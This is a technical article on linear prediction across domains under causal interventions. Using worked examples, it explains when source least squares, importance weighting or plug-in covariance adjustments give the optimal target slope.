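# Linear prediction across domains under causal interventions: adjusting source regression coefficients, and when invariance is optimal

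## The prediction problem and the causal model behind it

Linear regression predicts one quantity, the outcome, from a weighted sum of others, the features. An analyst collects cases where both are recorded, picks the weights that fit those cases best, and applies them to cases where only the features are available. This works well when the new cases come from the same population as the old ones, but often they don't. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024), in *Generative Invariance*, predict patients' kidney function from their blood pressure at one hospital in a clinical trial, using kidney measurements only from two other hospitals. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2024), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, fit a model of economic output to rural regions of Europe and apply it to historically urban ones.

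Statisticians call this problem domain adaptation. The analyst fits the model in the source domain, where the data include both features and outcomes, and uses it to predict outcomes in the target domain, where the data include only features. This situation is common because features tend to be easier to collect than outcomes. For example, a program can download a million images, but people have to label them.

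Source data can't help with prediction in a target domain that may differ from the source in any way, so every method restricts the difference. Some methods restrict the regression weights directly, for instance by assuming that only a few of them change. The work covered here instead restricts how the process that generates the data can change. Chen and Bühlmann (2021), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, treat source and target as two versions of one causal system, separated by an intervention, and compare adaptation methods in that setting. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, argue that assumptions about the data-generating process are often easier to make than assumptions about the weights. For example, an engineer may know that the lighting changed between two sets of photographs without knowing how that affects the regression weights.

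### Covariance and squared error

The variance of a quantity is the average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to be high together and zero when they have no linear relation. For features $X=(X_1,\dots,X_p)$, the feature covariance $\Sigma$ is the $p\times p$ matrix with the features' variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The cross-covariance $c$ is the vector of covariances between each feature and the outcome $Y$. The subscripts $S$ and $T$ mark source and target.

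A linear predictor has the form $\beta_0+\beta^\top X$, where $\beta_0$ is the intercept and the weight vector $\beta$ is the slope. Its risk in a domain is its mean squared error there, $R(\beta_0,\beta)=\mathbb{E}[(Y-\beta_0-\beta^\top X)^2]$. The analyst wants low risk in the target domain. Ordinary least squares on source data minimises source risk, and the resulting predictor may or may not have low target risk.

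### The linear structural causal model

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which generates that variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise stands for everything the model leaves out. Chen and Bühlmann use the linear version:

$$X = BX + bY + \varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=\omega^\top X+\varepsilon_Y .$$

The matrix $B$ holds the direct effects of the features on one another, the vector $b$ holds the effects of the outcome on the features, and $\omega$ holds the effects of the features on the outcome. Many entries will be zero, since most variables don't cause most others.

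Each of these equations describes how causes produce a variable, so it runs in only one direction, unlike an ordinary algebraic equation. One equation can be changed while the others stay the same, and the model then determines what happens to every variable downstream. In this literature, an intervention is any such change to an equation or its noise between domains, whether or not anyone intended it. A new scanner or a different patient population counts.

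The same equations can represent hidden causes. If an unobserved variable affects both a feature and the outcome, their noise terms are correlated. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) represents hidden confounders through dependent noise.

Interventions come in three kinds, and a system with a single feature shows how they differ. Let $Y=\varepsilon_Y$ and $X=Y+\varepsilon_X$, where the two noises are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $X$ has variance 2 and covariance 1 with $Y$. The best slope is the covariance divided by the variance of $X$, so the best prediction of $Y$ is $X/2$.

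If the noise mean shifts so that every $X$ is 3 higher, the best prediction becomes $(X-3)/2$, which changes only the intercept. If instead the noise variance rises from 1 to 4, the variance of $X$ becomes 5 while its covariance with $Y$ stays 1. The best slope falls to $1/5$ because $X$ is now a noisier measurement of $Y$. If the coefficient changes so that $X=2Y+\varepsilon_X$, with the original noise, the variance of $X$ is again $4+1=5$, but the covariance is 2 and the best slope is $2/5$.

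So an analyst who finds that the variance of $X$ has gone from 2 to 5 can't tell whether the measurement is noisier or the response is stronger, and the best slope under one explanation is twice that under the other. If the outcome may also change, there is a third explanation, because raising the variance of $Y$ to 4 also gives $X$ a variance of 5, and the best slope is then $4/5$.

Papers differ in which of these changes they allow. Chen and Bühlmann prove their results for shifted noise means and state that their theory does not cover a change in $B$. Ha and Chen treat changes to the noise, to $B$ and to $b$ as separate problems that need separate methods. The simulations in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (2022) change means, coefficients and noise variances together, for the outcome as well as the features, and use larger perturbations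 in the test data than in the training data.

An intervention on one variable can also change the distributions of the variables it affects. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, a shift in the noise of $X_1$ changes the distribution of both, although the equation for $X_2$ stays the same. A feature's mean can therefore differ between two hospitals even if its mechanism does not. Shen and colleagues separate these inherited changes from direct ones for this reason.

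### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Whether a given intervention matters for prediction depends on the direction of the causal arrows between features and outcome. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) drew the distinction the field now uses between causal prediction, which predicts an outcome from its causes, and anticausal prediction, which predicts it from its effects.

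*Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* (Blöbaum, Washio and Shimizu, 2016) illustrates causal and anticausal prediction with rain and a wet street. Suppose the street is always wet when it rains, and wet one time in ten when it doesn't, because somebody has been washing a car. Predicting the street from the rain is causal prediction, and the rule that rain means a wet street works equally well in dry and rainy climates. Predicting the rain from the street is anticausal. Where it rains half the time, a wet street means rain with probability $0.5/(0.5+0.05)$, about 91%. Where it rains one time in twenty, the probability is $0.05/(0.05+0.095)$, about 34%. The anticausal rule has to change with the frequency of rain, even though the mechanism that wets streets is the same in both places.

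The example assumes that the process turning a cause into an effect carries no information about how often the cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Schölkopf and colleagues call this independence of mechanism and input. The assumption seems plausible for rain, but it is less plausible when people choose the inputs with the results in mind.

In the linear SCM, causal prediction is the case $b=0$, and the outcome equation is $Y=\omega^\top X+\varepsilon_Y$. Anticausal prediction is the case $\omega=0$, so $Y=\varepsilon_Y$ and the features depend on $Y$. Anticausal problems are common. A doctor infers a disease from the symptoms it causes, and Ha and Chen add the example of a chemist who infers a concentration from the infrared spectrum it produces. Real problems often mix the two cases. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample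 Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of skin cancer, where some features are causes of the disease, others are symptoms, and one symptom may appear differently in patients with different skin tones.

The causal direction also determines what can be learned from unlabelled target data. When the features are causes of the outcome, their target distribution carries no information about how the outcome responds to them, so source OLS (least squares fitted on the source and applied unchanged) is hard to beat. When the features are effects, a change in the mechanism that produces them also changes their distribution, which an adjustment method can use to correct the source coefficients.

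### The oracle slope and the price of missing it

How good could a linear predictor in the target be? Take all variables as centred for the moment, so that means are zero and no intercept is needed. Write $v_T$ for the variance of the outcome in the target. Multiplying out the square gives

$$R_T(\beta)=v_T-2\beta^\top c_T+\beta^\top\Sigma_T\beta .$$

This is a bowl-shaped function of $\beta$ as long as $\Sigma_T$ is invertible, meaning that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Its gradient is $2\Sigma_T\beta-2c_T$, and setting that to zero gives the bottom of the bowl:

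$$\beta^\star=\Sigma_T^{-1}c_T .$$

This is the oracle slope, the inverse target feature covariance times the target cross-covariance. The name is apt, because computing it takes target outcomes, which the analyst doesn't have. Substituting $c_T=\Sigma_T\beta^\star$ back into the risk and completing the square gives

$$R_T(\beta)=\underbrace{v_T-c_T^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}c_T}_{\text{oracle risk}}+\underbrace{(\beta-\beta^\star)^\top\Sigma_T(\beta-\beta^\star)}_{\text{excess risk}} .$$

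Every linear predictor has at least the oracle risk. The remainder, the excess risk, depends on the choice of slope and is the squared distance from the oracle slope, measured with the target feature covariance. A slope error of a given size therefore adds risk in proportion to the variance of the target features along the direction of the error.

When the variables are not centered, the predictor also needs an intercept $\beta_0$, and the excess risk gains one more term, $(\beta_0+\beta^\top\mu_T-m_T)^2$, where $\mu_T$ is the target feature mean and $m_T$ is the target outcome mean. This term is the squared error of the average prediction.

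Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, have a tidy way to lay out the ingredients. They collect all second moments in one matrix,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}G & Z\\ Z^\top & S\end{pmatrix},$$

where the block $G$ describes the features alone, $Z$ the features with the outcome, and $S$ the outcome alone. The risk of any slope is then the quadratic form $(\beta,-1)\,M\,(\beta,-1)^\top$. For centred variables the three blocks in the target are $\Sigma_T$, $c_T$ and $v_T$. Unlabelled target data fill in the first and leave the other two empty.

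The missing $v_T$ matters little for choosing a predictor because it adds the same constant to the risk of every slope, but without it the size of the risk is unknown. The main problem is the missing $c_T$, along with the outcome mean $m_T$ when means can shift. Target features alone cannot rule out any slope. For any $\beta$, setting $c_T=\Sigma_T\beta$ and giving the outcome a variance larger than $\beta^\top\Sigma_T\beta$ yields a valid target distribution with exactly the observed features and $\beta$ as its oracle slope.

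Read the other way round, this gives a precise sense in which every estimator is an assumption about what is missing. An analyst who settles on a slope $\beta$ has in effect guessed that the target cross-covariance is $\hat c=\Sigma_T\beta$. The excess risk is then the price of the error in the guess:

$$(\hat c-c_T)^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}(\hat c-c_T).$$

The source data can inform the guess only through some belief about how $c_T$ relates to the source, and more source data will not supply that belief. Kostin and colleagues similarly point out that, when choosing features, no amount of source data can establish which ones keep the same relation to the outcome in the target.

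### One set of data, three accounts

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. There are two features and one outcome, all centred and Gaussian. The analyst has unlimited data, so sampling error plays no part, and finds

$$\Sigma_S=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad c_S=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_S=1,\quad \Sigma_T=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of $X_2$ has risen from 2 to 5, and nothing else about the features has changed. Centred Gaussian variables are fully described by their variances and covariances, so we could learn nothing more from the data. At least three causal accounts fit these numbers.

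In account A the features cause the outcome. The outcome equation is $Y=(X_1+X_2)/3+\varepsilon_Y$, with noise of variance $1/3$. It holds in both domains, and only the feature covariance changes between source and target. As a check on the source, multiplying $\Sigma_S$ by the slope $(1/3,1/3)$ gives the cross-covariance $(1,1)$. The features contribute $2/3$ to the outcome variance and the noise contributes $1/3$, for a total of 1. In the target, multiplying $\Sigma_T$ by the same slope gives the cross-covariance $(1,2)$.

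In account B the outcome causes the features. For example, suppose two instruments both measure $Y$, so that $X_1=Y+\varepsilon_1$ and $X_2=Y+\varepsilon_2$, where $Y$ and both noises are independent with variance 1. Each feature then has variance 2, and all the covariances are 1, as observed. In the target the second instrument has deteriorated, which raises the variance of $\varepsilon_2$ to 4 and the variance of $X_2$ to 5. The outcome is unchanged, and its cross-covariance with the features is still $(1,1)$.

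Account C has the same two instruments, but they measure a latent quantity $L$ of variance 1, with $X_1=L+\varepsilon_1$ and $X_2=L+\varepsilon_2$. In the source, $Y=L$, so the source is identical to the source of account B. In the target a hidden variable $Z$, independent of the rest and with variance 1, disturbs both the second instrument and the outcome:

$$X_2=L+\varepsilon_2+\sqrt3\,Z,\qquad Y=L-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}Z .$$

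The variance of $X_2$ is $1+1+3=5$, as required. Its covariance with $Y$ is $1-\sqrt3/\sqrt3=0$, so the target cross-covariance is $(1,0)$. This is an instance of a model in Ha and Chen in which a hidden variable enters the noise of both the features and the outcome in the target. In their notation, $Y$ still affects the features, with $X_1=Y+Z/\sqrt3+\varepsilon_1$ and $X_2=Y+4Z/\sqrt3+\varepsilon_2$.

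All three accounts agree on the first entry of the target cross-covariance. They disagree on one number, the covariance between $X_2$ and $Y$, which is 2, 1 or 0. Call it $t$. Inverting $\Sigma_T$ gives the oracle slope for any value of it:

$$\beta^\star=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}5&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\t\end{pmatrix}=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}5-t\\2t-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The oracle risk follows from $v_T-c_T^\top\beta^\star$.

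| Account | Target cross-covariance | Target outcome variance | Oracle slope | Oracle risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: features cause the outcome | (1, 2) | 4/3 | (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 |
| B: outcome causes the features, second one noisier | (1, 1) | 1 | (4/9, 1/9) | 4/9 |
| C: hidden variable disturbs second feature and outcome | (1, 0) | 4/3 | (5/9, −1/9) | 7/9 |

The best weight on $X_2$ is as large as the weight on $X_1$ in account A, a quarter as large in account B, and negative in account C. A predictor that uses the correct first entry of the cross-covariance but a value of $t$ that is off by $\delta$ has an excess risk of $2\delta^2/9$. Since everything is Gaussian, the oracle is the best predictor of any kind, so the same choice would arise with a neural network.

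Accounts A and B differ in causal direction, which an analyst can sometimes recover from the data. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that when an effect is a function of its cause plus independent noise, the data usually fit such a model in only one direction. The exception is a linear function with Gaussian noise, which is the case here, so the data cannot distinguish A from B. Ha and Chen give the conversion explicitly. A causal regression with slope $\beta$, feature covariance $\Sigma$ and outcome variance $v$ has the same distribution as an anticausal model with weights $b=\Sigma\beta/v$ and feature-noise covariance $\Sigma-v\,bb^\top$. With the numbers from account A, $b$ is $(1,1)$ and the noise covariance is the identity matrix, exactly as in account B's source.

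Dropping the Gaussian assumption does not help distinguish account B from account C. Let $Z$ have any distribution, and let the extra noise on the second instrument in account B also be $\sqrt3\,Z$. The features are then the same variables in both accounts. The accounts differ only in whether $Z$ also affects the outcome, which no measurement of the features can determine.

The data alone can't settle the matter, so a method has to add an assumption. *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Domain Adaptation in Gaussian Causal Models* (2026) assumes a known causal graph, which lets the method treat the target outcomes as missing data and fill them in. García Meixide and Ríos Insua do not need a graph. They write the outcome as $Y=\beta_c^\top X+\varepsilon_Y$, where $\beta_c$ is the causal slope, and assume that the covariance between the features and $\varepsilon_Y$ is the same in both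 domains. Subtracting the source cross-covariance from the target one then gives $c_T=c_S+(\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S)\beta_c$. In the example, the missing number becomes $t=1+3\beta_{c,2}$, where $\beta_{c,2}$ is the causal effect of $X_2$ on $Y$. That effect is $1/3$ in account A and 0 in account B, so the formula gives the correct values, 2 and 1. In account C the features have no effect on the outcome either, so the formula again gives 1, but the correct value is 0. The formula fails there because $Z$ changes the covariance between the features and $\varepsilon_Y$, which was assumed to be fixed.

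## When least squares on the source data is already optimal

The simplest predictor for the target is source OLS, with slope $\beta_S=\Sigma_S^{-1}c_S$. Using it amounts to assuming that the missing cross-covariance is $\Sigma_T\beta_S$. When that assumption holds, any adjustment to the slope makes the predictions worse.

### The residual condition

Let $r=Y-\beta_0-\beta_S^\top X$ be the residual of the source fit. In the source, $r$ has mean zero and zero covariance with every feature, because every least squares fit has those two properties. Neither of them has to hold in the target. The slope is optimal there exactly when the zero covariance carries over:

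$$\beta_S=\beta^\star\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Cov}_T(X,r)=0 .$$

The proof follows from expanding the covariance as $\mathrm{Cov}_T(X,r)=c_T-\Sigma_T\beta_S=\Sigma_T(\beta^\star-\beta_S)$. Since $\Sigma_T$ is invertible, this is zero only if the two slopes are equal. If it is a nonzero vector $g$, using $\beta_S$ adds $g^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}g$ to the target risk. The condition for the intercept is that $r$ has mean zero in the target. A nonzero mean also adds its square to the risk.

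In the running example, source OLS has slopes $(1/3,1/3)$ and a source risk of $1/3$ under all three accounts. These slopes imply a target cross-covariance of $\Sigma_T\beta_S=(1,2)$. The predictions have variance $\beta_S^\top\Sigma_T\beta_S=1$ on the target, so the target risk is $v_T-2\beta_S^\top c_T+1$.

| Account | Target covariance of residual and features | Risk of source OLS | Oracle risk | Risk of predicting the mean |
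|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: features cause the outcome | (0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| B: outcome causes the features | (0, −1) | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1 |
| C: hidden variable disturbs both | (0, −2) | 5/3 | 7/9 | 4/3 |

Under account A, nothing can improve on source OLS. Under account B, its risk is 1.5 times the oracle risk, but still lower than the risk of ignoring the features. Under account C, it does worse than ignoring them. The analyst can't compute the second column without target outcomes, so justifying source OLS requires knowledge of how the data arise.

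### When the features are the causes

In the main case where the condition holds, the features include every direct cause of $Y$ and none of its effects, the equation for $Y$ is linear and the same in both domains, and there is no hidden confounder.

The outcome equation is $Y=\alpha+\omega^\top X+\varepsilon_Y$. Since $Y$ doesn't enter the feature equations, solving them gives $X=(I-B)^{-1}\varepsilon_X$, which depends only on the feature noise. Without a hidden confounder, that noise is independent of $\varepsilon_Y$. So $X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are uncorrelated in the source, $c_S=\Sigma_S\omega$, and source OLS recovers $\beta_S=\omega$. Its residual is the outcome noise, which by the same argument is also uncorrelated with the features in the target, so the residual condition holds.

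The argument holds however the features change, whether in their means, their noise variances or their effects on one another. The variance of $\varepsilon_Y$ can also change, since this shifts the risk of source OLS and of the oracle by the same amount.

If one of the features is an effect of $Y$, then $X$ depends on $\varepsilon_Y$ and is correlated with it, so source OLS no longer recovers $\omega$. Whether this harms prediction depends on which equation the intervention changes. Suppose $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. If only the equation for $X_1$ changes, $Y$ and $X_2$ still respond to $X_1$ as before, and the best slopes stay the same. The best slopes can change when the intervention alters the equation for $Y$ or $X_2$, as with the deteriorating instrument in account B.

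A hidden confounder makes the two noises dependent. If $h=\mathrm{Cov}(X,\varepsilon_Y)$, the best slope in either domain is $\omega+\Sigma^{-1}h$. Changing the feature covariance $\Sigma$ changes this slope, even when $h$ is the same in both domains. With one feature of variance 1 and $h=1/2$, the source slope is $\omega+1/2$. If the feature's variance rises to 4, the best slope falls to $\omega+1/8$.

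An unmeasured direct cause $W$ of the outcome becomes part of the outcome noise. If $W$ also affects a feature, it is a hidden confounder. If a feature affects $W$, as when a drug lowers blood pressure through an unmeasured hormone, the source slope includes the effect that runs through $W$. That slope is wrong in the target if the drug's effect on the hormone has changed. If $W$ is unrelated to the features in both domains, leaving it out only adds noise.

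Finally, the outcome equation may change. Source OLS then recovers the old $\omega$, while the oracle uses the new one. If only $\alpha$ changes, the slope is still optimal but the intercept is wrong.

Chen and Bühlmann show in a small example how much damage an adjustment can do when none is needed. Three features have independent noise of variance 0.1, and the outcome is $Y=X_1+X_2+\varepsilon_Y$ with noise of variance 0.2. Every feature has mean 1 in the source and mean −1 in the target. Source OLS finds the slopes $(1,1,0)$ and reaches the oracle target risk of 0.200. They compare it with domain invariant projection (DIP), which here refits the source data under the constraint that the average prediction is the same in both domains. Its slopes are $(1/3,1/3,-2/3)$ and its target risk is 16.333. (The paper prints a target shift of +1 for the third feature and a DIP intercept of −2, but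 the risks it reports follow from −1 and +2.)

Nearly all of that risk comes from the constraint. The mean of the outcome falls from 2 to −2 because its causes fell. DIP keeps the average prediction at 2, so its predictions are too high by 4 on average, which adds 16 to the squared error.

Could some better use of the target features have helped? With unlimited source data there is nothing left to improve, but the answer is the same when data are scarce and the analyst is still estimating $\omega$. The likelihood of everything the analyst observes is

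$$\prod_{i\in\text{source}}p_S(x_i)\,p(y_i\mid x_i;\omega)\;\times\prod_{j\in\text{target}}p_T(x_j).$$

The coefficients $\omega$ appear only in the source terms. More target cases, however many, would therefore provide no further information about $\omega$, as long as nothing else links it to the feature distribution.

### Curved relationships and importance weighting

Linearity is the only condition that all of these cases share. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the features but not in the distribution of the outcome given the features. Source OLS is safe under every covariate shift only if the average outcome is a linear function of the features.

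If $X$ is a single Gaussian feature with variance 1 and $Y$ equals $X^2$ plus noise, the slope of the best line is twice the mean of $X$. If the mean is 1 in the source and 2 in the target, the best line changes from $2x$ to $4x-3$, although the curve is the same in both. Source OLS then has an excess risk of 5 in the target, 4 from the error in the slope and 1 from the error in the average prediction. The residual of the source fit contains the curvature that the line missed, which is uncorrelated with $X$ only under the source distribution. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) states the general rule that the least squares slope is the same for every feature distribution if and only if the conditional mean of the outcome is linear.

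Importance weighting corrects for this. It gives each source case the weight $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, so that cases of a kind more common in the target count for more. When the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ is the same in both domains,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(X)(Y-\beta_0-\beta^\top X)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_T\big[(Y-\beta_0-\beta^\top X)^2\big],$$

because multiplying the source density by $w$ turns it into the target density. Minimising the left side therefore gives the oracle, provided that the source has cases wherever the target does. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved that this ratio is the best choice of weights in large samples when the model is wrong, and that equal weights are best when it is right. For moderate samples the best choice lies in between, and Shimodaira selects it with an information criterion.

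Importance weighting can greatly increase the estimator's variance because a few cases with large ratios can dominate the fit. *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (Lei, Hu and Lee, 2021) gives the large-sample covariance of the weighted estimator, which contains the target average of $w(X)XX^\top$ times the squared error of the linear fit. For centred Gaussian features, that average is infinite if the variance in some direction more than doubles between source and target. In the running example, the variance of $X_2$ goes from 2 to 5. So under account A, where source OLS is already optimal, importance weighting would replace a finite-variance estimator with one whose variance formula gives infinity.

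Importance weighting also doesn't help under accounts B and C. The conditional mean of $Y$ in the source is linear with slopes $(1/3,1/3)$, so with unlimited data every reweighting of the source returns the same slopes. Importance weighting corrects for a poor linear approximation to a stable relationship, not for a change in the relationship itself.

Reweighting the data does not change the slope when the conditional mean is linear, so it can also be used to check linearity. Buja and colleagues repeatedly refit a regression of homeless counts in Los Angeles census tracts, each time putting most of the weight on tracts near a different value of one feature. The coefficient on the percentage of minority residents is negative where that percentage is low and positive where it is high, so a single slope for it depends heavily on which tracts are in the sample. This would give an analyst reason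 to worry about applying the model to another city.

Passing the check is weaker evidence. The check covers only the range of features in the source, and the companion paper, *Models as Approximations I* (2014), points out that a wrong linear model can look right over a narrow range. The source data in the running example are also identical under all three accounts, so they would pass under each.

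### A mean shift when the features are effects

Source OLS can also have the right slope when the outcome causes the features. If the intervention only shifts the means of the noise terms, all variances and covariances stay the same, so $\Sigma_T=\Sigma_S$, $c_T=c_S$ and $\beta^\star=\beta_S$, although the intercept may be wrong. This holds for any linear SCM, whichever way the arrows point and whether or not there are hidden confounders.

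Chen and Bühlmann work out the cost for the anticausal case. Let the outcome have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in both domains, and let the features follow $X=BX+bY+a+\varepsilon_X$, where $a$ is a shift equal to $a_S$ in the source and $a_T$ in the target. Write $\Omega$ for the covariance of the feature noise and $\kappa=\sigma^2b^\top\Omega^{-1}b$, which measures how strongly the features reflect the outcome relative to their noise. Their Theorem 1 gives

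$$R_T(\text{source OLS})=\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\kappa}}_{\text{oracle risk}}+\underbrace{\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,b^\top\Omega^{-1}(a_S-a_T)}{1+\kappa}\right)^2}_{\text{intercept error}} .$$

The second term is the squared mean of the residual in the target. It grows with the square of the shift, without limit. It is zero if the shift doesn't affect the predictions, for instance if it only moves a feature with zero weight.

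Their second example reverses the arrows of the first. The outcome has variance 0.2 and affects the first two features with coefficient 1. As before, the feature noise has variance 0.1 and the feature shifts are 1 in the source and −1 in the target. Here $\kappa=4$, so the oracle risk is $0.2/5=0.040$. The slopes are $(2/5,2/5,0)$ in both domains, but the best intercept is $-4/5$ in the source and $+4/5$ in the target. Every source OLS prediction is therefore 1.6 below the best target prediction, and the target risk is $0.040+1.6^2=2.600$, compared with 0.200 for predicting zero for everyone.

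The feature means fall by 2 in both examples. In the first, the outcome falls with them and the source intercept is right. In the second, the outcome doesn't change, and an analyst who knows this can correct the intercept using only the target feature means.

### Estimating the slope from a limited sample

So far source OLS has meant the fit to unlimited source data. With $n$ source cases the fitted slope $\hat\beta$ differs from $\beta_S$ by chance, and that difference adds risk in the target even when $\beta_S=\beta^\star$. Suppose the outcome equation is linear and stable, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The sampling covariance of $\hat\beta$ is then approximately $\sigma^2\Sigma_S^{-1}/n$. Excess risk measures slope errors with the target covariance, so its expected value is

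$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\beta-\beta^\star)^\top\Sigma_T(\hat\beta-\beta^\star)\big]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{-1}\big).$$

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two covariances have the same principal directions, the trace here equals the target variance divided by the source variance, summed over those directions. The source data give an imprecise slope along a direction in which the source features hardly vary, and this matters a lot if the target features vary widely along it. Without a shift, the trace equals the number of features.

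*Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift* (Hou and Zheng, 2026) includes the intercept, which adds $1+(\mu_T-\mu_S)^\top\Sigma_S^{-1}(\mu_T-\mu_S)$ to the trace. Predictions are less precise far from the centre of the source data, so a mean shift increases the excess risk here too. In the running example under account A, the shift raises the trace from 2 to 4 and the excess risk from $3\sigma^2/n$ to $5\sigma^2/n$. With $n=100$, the excess risk is about 0.017, on top of an oracle risk of 0.333. Unlike the errors in accounts B and C, it shrinks toward zero as the source sample grows.

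In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove that, for linear regression with Gaussian noise, no estimator using the same sample can beat the worst-case rate of least squares by more than a logarithmic factor. Least squares here is maximum likelihood on source data alone. Once $n$ is large enough, its excess risk is at most a constant times the trace divided by $n$, up to a logarithmic factor. Every estimator, even one designed with full knowledge of the target feature distribution, has an expected excess risk of at least one fiftieth of the trace divided by $n$ for some value of the true coefficients. The factor of fifty still leaves room for improvements that would matter in practice.

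An analyst who knows that the coefficients can't be very large can use some of that room. Lei and colleagues limit the length of the coefficient vector and minimise the worst-case risk. If the source and target covariances have the same principal directions, the best estimator that is linear in the outcomes multiplies the least squares coefficient in direction $i$ by $1-\lambda/\sqrt{t_i}$, or by zero if that is negative. Here $t_i$ is the target variance in that direction, and $\lambda$ depends on the noise, the sample size and the limit. This shrinks coefficients most where the target features vary least, since errors there add little to the target risk. This estimator's worst-case risk is within 25% of the best that any estimator can achieve. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, extend this kind of result to arbitrary pairs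 of covariances. They assume directly that one coefficient vector minimises both source and target risk, and find that the optimal estimator is again a linear transformation of the source fit.

Unlabelled target features are therefore useful even when the features are causes. They show which errors in the coefficients will greatly increase prediction error on the target, although they carry no information about the coefficients themselves. The benefit shrinks as the sample grows, because $\lambda$ goes to zero and the estimator approaches ordinary least squares.

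Hou and Zheng ask what an analyst gains from also knowing the mean and variance of the outcome in the target, for example from a census or a disease registry. If the outcome equation is stable, the outcome variance must satisfy $v_T=\beta^\top\Sigma_T\beta+\sigma^2$, which puts one constraint on the coefficients. The gain is about one coefficient's worth of sampling error. With three uncorrelated features of variance 1 and no shift, the squared error of the slopes, in units of $\sigma^2/n$, is 3 for least squares. It is $2+\sigma^2/(2\lVert\beta\rVert^2)$ for their method that needs the least computation, which rescales the least squares predictions to have the known variance. This method improves on least squares only if $\sigma^2<2\lVert\beta\rVert^2$. Another method, which needs more computation, adds a penalty for missing the known mean and variance. Its error is $2+\sigma^2/(2\lVert\beta\rVert^2+\sigma^2)$,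 which is always at least slightly better than least squares. With fifty features, the saving would still be only about one unit out of fifty.

The known outcome variance may be more useful for testing the assumption than for estimation. In the running example, a stable outcome equation implies a target outcome variance of $1+1/3=4/3$. Under account B the variance is 1, so an analyst who got this figure from a registry could tell that source OLS is not optimal. Under account C the variance is 4/3, so the analyst would see no problem and would keep using a predictor that does worse than the mean.

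## Replacing source means and covariances with target ones

The oracle slope is $\Sigma_T^{-1}c_T$, and unlabelled target data supply the first factor. An analyst who believes that the cross-covariance is the same in both domains can take the second factor from the source:

$$\beta_P=\Sigma_T^{-1}c_S=\Sigma_T^{-1}\Sigma_S\beta_S .$$

This is the plug-in estimator. Its second form follows from $c_S=\Sigma_S\beta_S$. To correct the source slope, the estimator multiplies it by $\Sigma_S$, which undoes the division by the source covariance in least squares, and then by $\Sigma_T^{-1}$, which divides by the target covariance instead. With a single feature, it multiplies the source slope by the source variance over the target variance.

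If $c_S=c_T$, the plug-in slope is the oracle slope. Otherwise its excess risk is $(c_S-c_T)^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}(c_S-c_T)$.

### When the cross-covariance stays the same

In anticausal prediction the features follow $X=BX+bY+\varepsilon_X$. Solving for $X$ and taking the covariance with $Y$ gives

$$c=(I-B)^{-1}\big(\sigma^2b+\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_X,Y)\big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome. The feature noise enters only through its covariance with $Y$. If that covariance is zero in both domains, the noise variances and the correlations between the noise terms can change in any way without affecting $c$. So the plug-in slope is optimal when the outcome causes the features and the intervention changes only the feature noise. Ha and Chen note this as a special case of their hidden-variable model, in which a disturbance $Z$ enters the target noise. If $Z$ affects the features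 but not the outcome, the plug-in estimator needs no target outcomes.

In this case the oracle slope also has an explicit form. Writing $\Omega_T$ for the target covariance of the feature noise and $\kappa_T=\sigma^2b^\top\Omega_T^{-1}b$,

$$\beta^\star=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\kappa_T}(I-B)^\top\Omega_T^{-1}b .$$

When the features don't affect one another and their noises are independent, the weight on each feature is proportional to its entry in $b$ divided by its noise variance. The plug-in estimator therefore gives less weight to an instrument that has become noisier, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate the noise or know $b$ and $B$.

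A change in $b$, $B$ or $\sigma^2$ generally breaks the assumption. In the earlier one-feature example, where the feature's variance rose from 2 to 5, the plug-in slope is $1/5$ regardless of why the variance rose. This slope is correct only if the measurement became noisier.

Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, prove a result that also covers features that cause the outcome. They allow hidden confounders, but assume that interventions leave the outcome equation unchanged and only add terms to the feature noise that are uncorrelated with the original noise. The covariance between the features and $Y-\beta_c^\top X$, where $\beta_c$ is the causal slope, is then the same in every domain. García Meixide and Ríos Insua assume the same invariance, so their formula $c_T=c_S+(\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S)\beta_c$ applies. The plug-in assumption therefore holds if $(\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S)\beta_c$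 is zero, which is true if no feature causes the outcome, or if the features that do cause it keep their variances and all their covariances with other features. If outcomes are available from two source domains and the difference between their feature covariance matrices is invertible, the analyst can estimate $\beta_c$ by applying the formula to that pair, and then correct $c_S$ before plugging it in.

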